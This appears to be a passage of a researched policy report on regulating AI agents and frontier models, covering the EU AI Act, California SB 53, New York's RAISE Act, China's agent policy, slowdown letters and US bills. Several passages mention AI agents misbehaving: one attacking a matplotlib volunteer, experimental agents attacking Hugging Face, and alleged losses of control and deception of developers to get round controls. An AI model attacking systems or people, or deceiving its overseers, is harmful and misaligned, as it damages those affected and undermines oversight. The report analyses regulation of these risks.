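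A builder can't avoid these duties by adding a human supervisor. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it can't change what the system is for. The Act therefore does little about needless autonomy as such. A simple program that ranks job applicants for a manager can be high-risk, while a coding agent that works unsupervised for days usually isn't.

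In July 2026 the EU postponed several of these duties and added two bans. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rule for builders | Applies from | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | February 2025 | No |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No |
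| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Label AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 December 2026 | Postponed |
| No AI that makes sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 | New |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| Duties for safety components in products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

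The EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems so that technical standards and support would be ready before enforcement began, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Until enforcement begins, a developer can sell an AI recruitment agent in Europe without meeting the Act's oversight requirements.

### Where agents fit the Act badly

The high-risk rules assume that a product has an intended purpose, which is hard to state for an agent that can do almost any office task. DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because users could use them for a listed purpose. A clinic that buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk purpose, can legally become the agent's provider and take on the builder's duties, even though it has never seen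 the agent's code. The law is less clear if a manager only tells the agent to fill a vacancy and the agent ranks the applicants without being told to.

*The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, points out that the duty to tell people about an AI also doesn't cover agents that only communicate with other machines. An agent should identify itself when it emails four colleagues about a meeting, but it need not when it fills in a clinic's booking form, even if its mistakes give a receptionist an hour's extra work.

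People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as users under the Act. The operator who left MJ Rathbun running after it attacked a matplotlib volunteer might have been exempt from those duties if based in Europe. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. OpenAI never intended to release the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the Act probably would not have covered that test.

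### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier models, whether or not they run inside agents. Both laws define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

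| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Same |
| Report with each new frontier model | Intended uses, risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
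| Filing before work begins | None | A statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

A safety framework sets out how a company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it will do about the risk. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. One kind of incident they list is a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight", which describes an agent. But most of the harm in the earlier cases, such as invented bug reports and the cost of cleaning up after a break-in, is far below these thresholds.

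The definition of a critical safety incident is almost as narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to produce it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't require it to report the attack. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, which excludes many near misses. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

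A hypothetical company with revenue of $20 billion a year earns about $2.3 million an hour. California's maximum penalty for one violation would equal less than half an hour of that revenue, New York's $3 million about 80 minutes, and the EU's 3%, or $600 million, about 11 days. The state penalties alone would hardly persuade such a company to delay a profitable release, though bad publicity or an investigation might.

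SB 53 may do more for employees than for outsiders. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report to the authorities a violation or a specific, substantial danger of catastrophe. This gives a few engineers some of the legal protection that professional codes don't provide, but it would not protect an engineer who refuses to release an undertested booking agent.

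### China's policy and the OpenClaw notices

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued the country's first policy specifically for agents, which is translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The policy calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent decides and to have the final say. In the dentist example, the agent might look for free slots by itself but need permission before it asks colleagues to move a meeting.

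Under the policy, regulators will decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, the policy relies mainly on companies' own assessments and on the platforms that distribute agents. Its governance chapter sets no deadline for builders and no fines, so penalties must come from other laws. In Zhao, *China's new AI rules*, a lawyer describes a wider move from broad principles to detailed rules, including new ones on AI ethics and human-like AI.

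The same policy promotes agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) presents the policy as part of a plan to raise adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products above 70% by 2027. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Such a target gives officials and state companies a reason to install agents where a fixed program would do.

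China restricted OpenClaw, the free personal agent that MJ Rathbun ran on, more abruptly. In March 2026 government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office computers, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to report existing copies for checks and possible removal. ThePrint's version of the story adds that certain employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. China's cybersecurity emergency centre also published a warning, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*.

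These notices limited where people could use OpenClaw but left developers free to keep improving it. They came four months after its release, whereas Europe's duties for high-risk uses will start more than three years after the AI Act became law. A government can move that fast when it is instructing its own offices and companies, but it can also make mistakes quickly because nobody outside has a chance to object first.

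### Which rules slow development

No rule here limits how quickly a company may train more capable models. The ones that could slow or stop the release or use of an agent are these:

- **EU bans:** a builder can't sell an agent for a prohibited practice.
- **EU high-risk duties:** from December 2027, a builder must complete the required assessments before selling an agent for a listed use.
- **EU systemic-risk duties:** a company may have to delay a powerful model while it tests it and reduces its risks, and the Commission can order it off the market.
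- **China's sector controls:** regulators can refuse a use, require tests or order a recall.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure, as do the EU's labelling rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. But both state laws also penalise a large company for breaking its own framework, so if the company commits there not to release a model until certain safeguards work, that commitment is enforceable. This gives a cautious company a reason to avoid firm commitments. It can write a vaguer one to begin with, or change it later and publish its reasons within 30 days.

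New York's filing rule looks more like a licence, because a large developer can't develop or run a frontier model in the state without a current statement. But the regulator has no power under the act to reject a statement because the model is dangerous. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that clause was dropped from the final act. Similarly, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing SB 53, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

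### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

The best-studied restriction, which predates all of these rules, is Italy's block on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority imposed it on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted it near the end of the month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

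The data are public GitHub records for just over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in Italy with the change in Austria and France, which had no block. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new software version on a given day rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by 1.0 point in Italy. The 1.2-point difference is half the average chance of 2.4%.

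The 50% figure applies only to software releases, which are rare. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an organisation. Of the 16 estimates of the ban's effect in the main results, only this one was statistically significant. With 16 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one significant result by chance. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky had a reason to prefer releases, because publishing a stable version requires finished code.

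A larger study that replaced this one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached a very different conclusion. It added Spain, covered more than 36,000 users, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days after the block, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Experienced users produced about as much code as before but resolved somewhat fewer reported problems.

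One explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and beginners lost time because they couldn't spot the errors. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction. The study doesn't support the claim that the block halved programmers' output, and it suggests that some users may have been better off without the tool for a few days.

Both studies found that people tried to get round the block. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Over that week, the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher than expected. Some people who searched for VPNs may not have used one, and many employers forbid them on work devices. But some people clearly evaded the block, so the measured effects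 are probably smaller than they would have been if no one could evade it.

We can learn little from this about limits on building agents. The block stopped people in one country from using a finished product, and it was too short to affect what anyone invented. Programmers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, which was designed for code. A limit on development would apply to a handful of large companies that can't evade it with a VPN, and its main effects would appear years later, as products that were delayed or never released. The studies also didn't measure any benefit to the people whose data the authority wanted to protect, so they couldn't show whether the block was worthwhile.

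They are more relevant to limits on using agents. People will get around a ban within days if the product is freely available across the border, and OpenClaw is easier to get than ChatGPT was because anyone can copy it.

### Evidence since 2025

Incident reports should eventually give better evidence, but the public has seen little from the new reporting systems. California will publish its first summary in 2027 at the earliest, without naming companies, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI left many losses of control out of its public disclosures. If so, voluntary disclosure misses a lot, but SB 53 might not cover the missing incidents either, since few of them are likely to have injured anyone.

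There is also little enforcement to judge by. The European Commission has had the power to fine companies that make general-purpose models for only four months, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office. The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. Companies may already be changing their behaviour to avoid future fines, but it is hard to tell which changes they would have made anyway.

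Some agents have reached Europe late. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to American subscribers in January 2025 and extended it to most other countries in February, but not to the EU. ChatGPT agent was also unavailable in the EU when it launched in July 2025. OpenAI said it was still working on European access and didn't name a law as the reason. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses can't have applied directly, because they still aren't in force. Privacy and competition law are other possible causes.

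A delay of this kind deprives Europeans of some convenience and perhaps some income, but it also lets them learn from mistakes made elsewhere. This works only if somebody else goes first and European regulators and companies look at what happened.

### Small firms and work moving abroad

The two state laws require little of small firms, although critics say that laws like these burden such firms and drive work abroad. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model is usually not a frontier developer. One that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million has to publish a shorter report and disclose serious incidents, and SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

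The argument is stronger against the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which apply based on how a system is used, whatever the size of the firm that built it. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no quality management system, which the Act requires for high-risk products, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The lower figure is about 10% of yearly sales for a firm that sells €2 million, and 0.01% for one that sells €2 billion. The Act sets lower maximum fines for small firms, but that doesn't make compliance cheaper. On the other hand, a rejected job applicant suffers the same harm whether a large or a small firm built the agent.

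Conflicting state laws could also be a burden. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The conflict between the California and New York laws is small, because they require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. But the laws may diverge, because New York's financial regulator can add requirements, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

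Moving abroad would do little to help a company avoid these laws. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever they built it, and the RAISE Act covers models that operate even partly in New York. To escape both, a company would have to give up its customers there. Laboratories also have little reason to move their researchers, because the AI Act largely exempts research before release. A company is more likely to sell its agent elsewhere first, as OpenAI did with Operator.

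The company behind Manus, an agent its makers promoted as fully autonomous, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. China's policy on agents came out the following year, so it can't have caused the move. Shortly before issuing that policy, China ordered the reversal of Manus's sale to a foreign buyer. PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* treats the case as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive. A government that wants to keep an industry can try to stop it from leaving, whatever safety rules it has.

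OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, almost a year after SB 53 took effect. This counts against the prediction that any state law would drive them out, but SB 53 requires little beyond what they were already publishing. A law that made them wait several months before each release would be a much harder test.

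## Open letters for a slowdown and the bills in Congress that followed

No American law limits how fast companies may build more powerful AI. Campaigners asked for a temporary halt in an open letter in March 2023, and employees of the leading AI companies made a milder request in July 2026. Members of Congress have drafted bills much stricter than the California and New York laws, but by December 2026 none had passed.

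### What the two letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules. Companies could keep selling their existing products, and most AI research could continue.

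The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the text. The signers worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. They didn't name these tools, which might include inspections of data centres or a way to check how much computing a company has used to train a model.

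| | March 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 | Build the tools for a possible slowdown |
| Start | At once, for at least six months | No date |
| Who should act | AI labs, or governments if the labs didn't | The US government, working with other countries |
| Who could sign | Anyone | Employees of frontier AI companies |
| Signatures | 31,810 | 1,324 by early August |

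Most of the well-known signers in 2023 worked outside the leading labs. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, though three DeepMind researchers also signed, according to The Decoder. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that pranksters added some false names before the official launch, so the total is only a rough measure of support.

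The signers of the 2026 letter worked at AI companies. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. Almost a quarter were anonymous. thezvi reprints an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were more willing to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

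Signers disagreed about what should happen next, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing them without waiting for the government, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders worry about the pace of AI, but not that they support any particular limit.

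### What the 2023 letter changed

No leading lab paused. Google was training its Gemini models by May 2023, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year he signed the letter. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, reported by TIME, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement did not commit them to anything.

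The Future of Life Institute believed its letter had helped in other ways. It reported that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, had used the letter to press governments to adopt UNESCO's AI ethics principles faster. Three years later, a Senate bill quoted the letter at length. The letter's effect on public opinion is much harder to judge, because GPT-4 was alarming many people in the same weeks.

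Amodei has since said that a pause in 2023 made little sense. One argument for this view is that safety researchers had little to study then. thezvi quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless, but now believes six extra months might be decisive because agents have made the best safety researchers much faster. Bostrom argues similarly for a late pause.

However, laws and inspections take years to set up, no matter how powerful the models are. The 2026 signers, including Amodei, complained that the tools for a slowdown did not exist. If companies and governments had started work on them during a pause in 2023, some might be ready by now.

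### Why the 2026 signers turned to government

The 2023 letter relied mainly on the labs to stop together. By 2026, many of their employees thought competition made this unrealistic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the problem to a well-known puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. The table uses invented numbers to show how well each does.

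| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing or 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing or 2 by racing. Racing gives A an extra 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both companies race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. A promise to slow doesn't solve the problem, since each company would still gain 1 by breaking it.

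A government can make slowing down the better choice by punishing companies that race, provided the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than 1. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 5; with a 50% chance, more than 2. If nobody can detect cheating, no penalty is large enough, which is a good reason to build detection tools before asking anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the labs want a neutral, government-backed body that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

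The companies might keep an agreement without a government if they faced this choice repeatedly. A company that broke the agreement would gain 1 at first, but would then lose 1 in every later round because its rival would race too. It would lose overall if there were more than one later round. But recursive self-improvement might give the company that cheated such a large lead that its rival never caught up, and then there would be no later rounds.

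The payoffs in the table may also be wrong. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. If so, a company that raced alone might get 2 instead of 4, and A would do best to slow down whenever B did. Each company would then only need to trust the other to slow down. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed in 2026, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs, in China and the United States, see that the others want to slow down too. If he is right, a letter could help a great deal, but it would do little under the table's payoffs.

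American companies have another reason to involve the government. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they sell, and at least two signers mentioned it as an obstacle. The law exists because such agreements often benefit companies at their customers' expense. The table leaves out customers and everyone else an agent might help or harm, so we can't use it to judge whether a slowdown would be good for society.

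### Sanders's moratorium and ban

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it would do | Status in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | 25 March | Halt construction of AI data centres | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Not passed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Produce voluntary standards for using agents | Not passed |
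| AI Risk Management and Security Act | 29 September | Set binding standards and give the government early access to models | Not passed, after one senator objected |
| White House accord | 29 September | Have companies check their own models | Signed, but voluntary |

The dates are those on which the sponsors announced the bills or, for the fourth, asked the Senate to pass it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would forbid companies to build or upgrade AI data centres until Congress passed laws with a long list of safeguards. These laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and include policies to prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth. They would also have to stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and let local communities reject them.

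Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez describe the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But the bill restricts the construction of data centres, so a company could still train models and run agents in its existing ones while its algorithms improved. Progress might then jump when construction resumed. Companies that already owned a lot of computing power would have an advantage over newcomers.

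Sanders's later bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would restrict the models themselves. He introduced it with Representative Greg Casar. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, developers would have to pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a model review process. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A company that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

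Dissolution would be a very large penalty in the two-company game. If it reduced a company's payoff by 100, even a 2% chance of detection would stop the company from racing. This assumes that courts would be willing to close a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The bill's summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of mental tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. If it does, the bill might ban a product already on sale. Sanders describes superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which is a much higher standard.

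### Standards for agents and the bill that Cruz blocked

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only bill in the table specifically about agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as Sanders's ban. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines on how organisations can deploy agents safely, according to Common Dreams. The guidelines might be useful mainly to careful companies, since careless ones could ignore them.

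The Common Dreams opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026) favours a stricter approach, with enforceable limits on agents' authority, compulsory incident reports and independent evaluation before deployment. This would turn something like least agency into law. Regulators would have to decide how much authority each kind of task requires, but not how intelligent a system is.

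Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed binding rules in his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill and the exchange on the Senate floor. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of frontier models would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

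Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill gave too much power to the board and the department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the growing number of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies preparing for the biggest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves.

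One senator stopped the bill that day by blocking a shortcut to passing it. The bill did not have a number yet, and nobody knows how the Senate would have voted. It would probably have had a modest effect on the pace of AI. A company that already spent six weeks testing a finished model could have given the board access during those weeks and lost no time. Like the EU AI Act, the access rule probably wouldn't have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, though the board's standards might have.

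Cruz was negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that they had not reached agreement. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would do more to slow releases than Warner's early-access plan, because the government could block a release altogether. The draft would also override state AI laws.

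Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to require federal testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might decide to pay the minimum fine and carry on. In September 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). John Kennedy, another Republican, was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill. Senators expected none of these bills to move soon, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

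### The White House accord

A few hours after Cruz's objection, the White House released a voluntary accord between President Trump and six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that a developer of frontier models should have:

- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
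- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work.
- **An outside auditor** or evaluator that checks them independently.
- **A committee of the company's board** that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord fits the Hugging Face attack better than a rule about releases would, because it covers training and asks companies to prevent models from hacking other systems. An outside auditor might make a breach easier to detect, but the accord contains no penalty, so in the two-company game a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". The text says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

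The Trump administration had already slowed some releases without a new law. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Five senators complained that the standards behind such decisions were unclear (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Companies that can't predict these decisions don't know which safety measures would get a model released.

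### A state framework and a delay to 2040

State officials have proposed a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. Judging by its name, the agreement would be voluntary, so it would have the same weakness as a promise between A and B unless somebody could detect and punish cheating. States have some experience to draw on, since California and New York can fine large developers that break their transparency laws. But they can't bind companies that operate entirely abroad, and Congress could override them. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes the summer's incidents as a "warning shot".

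The AI Futures Project, the research group that Lifland belongs to, has published "AI 2040: Plan A", a plan for the world to delay the most powerful AI until about 2040. That is roughly 14 years away, while campaigners in 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months.

Under Bostrom's formula, described earlier, such a long wait would rarely be best. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone starts at 50%, the best wait is never more than about ten years, however quickly safety improves. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 14 years. Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to future generations, so someone who does give them weight could support a longer delay at a lower risk.

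### How much credit the 2026 letter deserves

Several of the bills are older than the letter. Sanders announced his data centre moratorium four months before it, and Hawley introduced his testing bill ten months before. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Republican bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, has a drafting date of 22 July, six days before the letter. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban after the letter, but MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office justified it by citing the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Those incidents would probably have led to new bills even if no employee had signed the letter.

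The signers asked for an international effort to make a slowdown possible, and the government hasn't delivered that either. The accord has no foreign signatories, and its four layers are checks on individual companies, which might all pass them while racing as fast as before.

The letter may have had more influence on the companies. The day after it appeared, Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. But Axios reported that he also said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and in June Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. So the letter partly expressed what company leaders already thought. It made their agreement public, and some companies later proposed limits on their own pace. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became more hopeful about the future, largely because of the letter, though he stressed that his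 probabilities were guesses.

### Objections and how supporters answer them

Cruz's worry about China is strongest if the United States slows down alone. If Chinese labs were nine months behind, a six-month American pause would cut the lead to three months, and a one-year pause would put China ahead. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That was a fair defence of the six-month pause it proposed, but it doesn't support a longer one. Even a short pause may be riskier now, because Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap, according to Axios.

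The 2026 signers tried to answer this by asking for an international effort. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should keep its lead, and that any slowdown must be enforceable and must not reward countries that stay out. Nolan reports that some experts suggest a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. AI may be harder to monitor than missiles, because a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one serving ordinary customers.

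Sanders's data centre bill would instead put pressure on other countries by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that cover safety, jobs, wealth and the environment as the bill requires, so American allies would lose access along with China. Warner has an easier case to make, because a 45-day access rule would delay American companies only slightly. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) reports his view that stronger safety rules don't mean losing the race.

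Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Leading companies could benefit from rules that keep others from catching up, and OpenAI's part in wording the letter invites suspicion. Some signers share the concern. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would give a few people control of AI. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that regulating only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use, where outsiders couldn't examine them.

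Defenders can reply that leaving the companies alone gives them even more control. The accord is an extreme case, because each company chooses its own auditor and faces no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings. A proposal can also be good even if it suits the company that makes it. The more useful questions are whether an independent body would enforce the rules and whether they would also apply to the leading companies' internal models.

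Critics also complain about vague definitions. In 2023 nobody could say exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the Future of Life Institute suggested using training compute instead. An earlier Warner bill, published in July (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. A developer might not know whether its model qualified until a regulator decided.

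Exact numbers don't always help. Under Sanders's moratorium, a site counts as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and has liquid cooling for individual components, which could include a supercomputer for weather forecasts. A site of any size also counts if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. Dawn Song of Meta, who signed the 2026 letter, warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk, and proposed rigorous measurements of danger instead. Such measurements would be better in principle, but researchers still have to develop them. Until they do, a computing threshold that regulators review every year may be the best compromise.

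Axios reports that some people see talk of an AI apocalypse as hype that makes the industry's products sound more powerful than they are, and think society should concentrate on AI's effects on people now. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues instead that the 2026 letter plays down the danger. In comments that thezvi reprints, he says experts disagree about whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would close a bridge immediately if its engineers disagreed like that.

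Both criticisms are weaker against the 2026 letter than against a demand for an immediate halt. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he doesn't think the current pace is dangerous, because he wants people to be able to slow down later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing the tools costs $1 million and that there is a 5% chance of needing them to prevent a loss of $100 million. The preparation would then prevent an average loss of $5 million, for a net benefit of $4 million. Critics can reply that a government might misuse the tools or apply them too early, and an expected loss of more than $4 million from such mistakes would outweigh the benefit.

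### The Congress that meets in January

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a hearing. Cruz will no longer control the Commerce Committee's agenda, but he can still block unanimous consent. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Trump could veto any bill he thinks the accord has made unnecessary.

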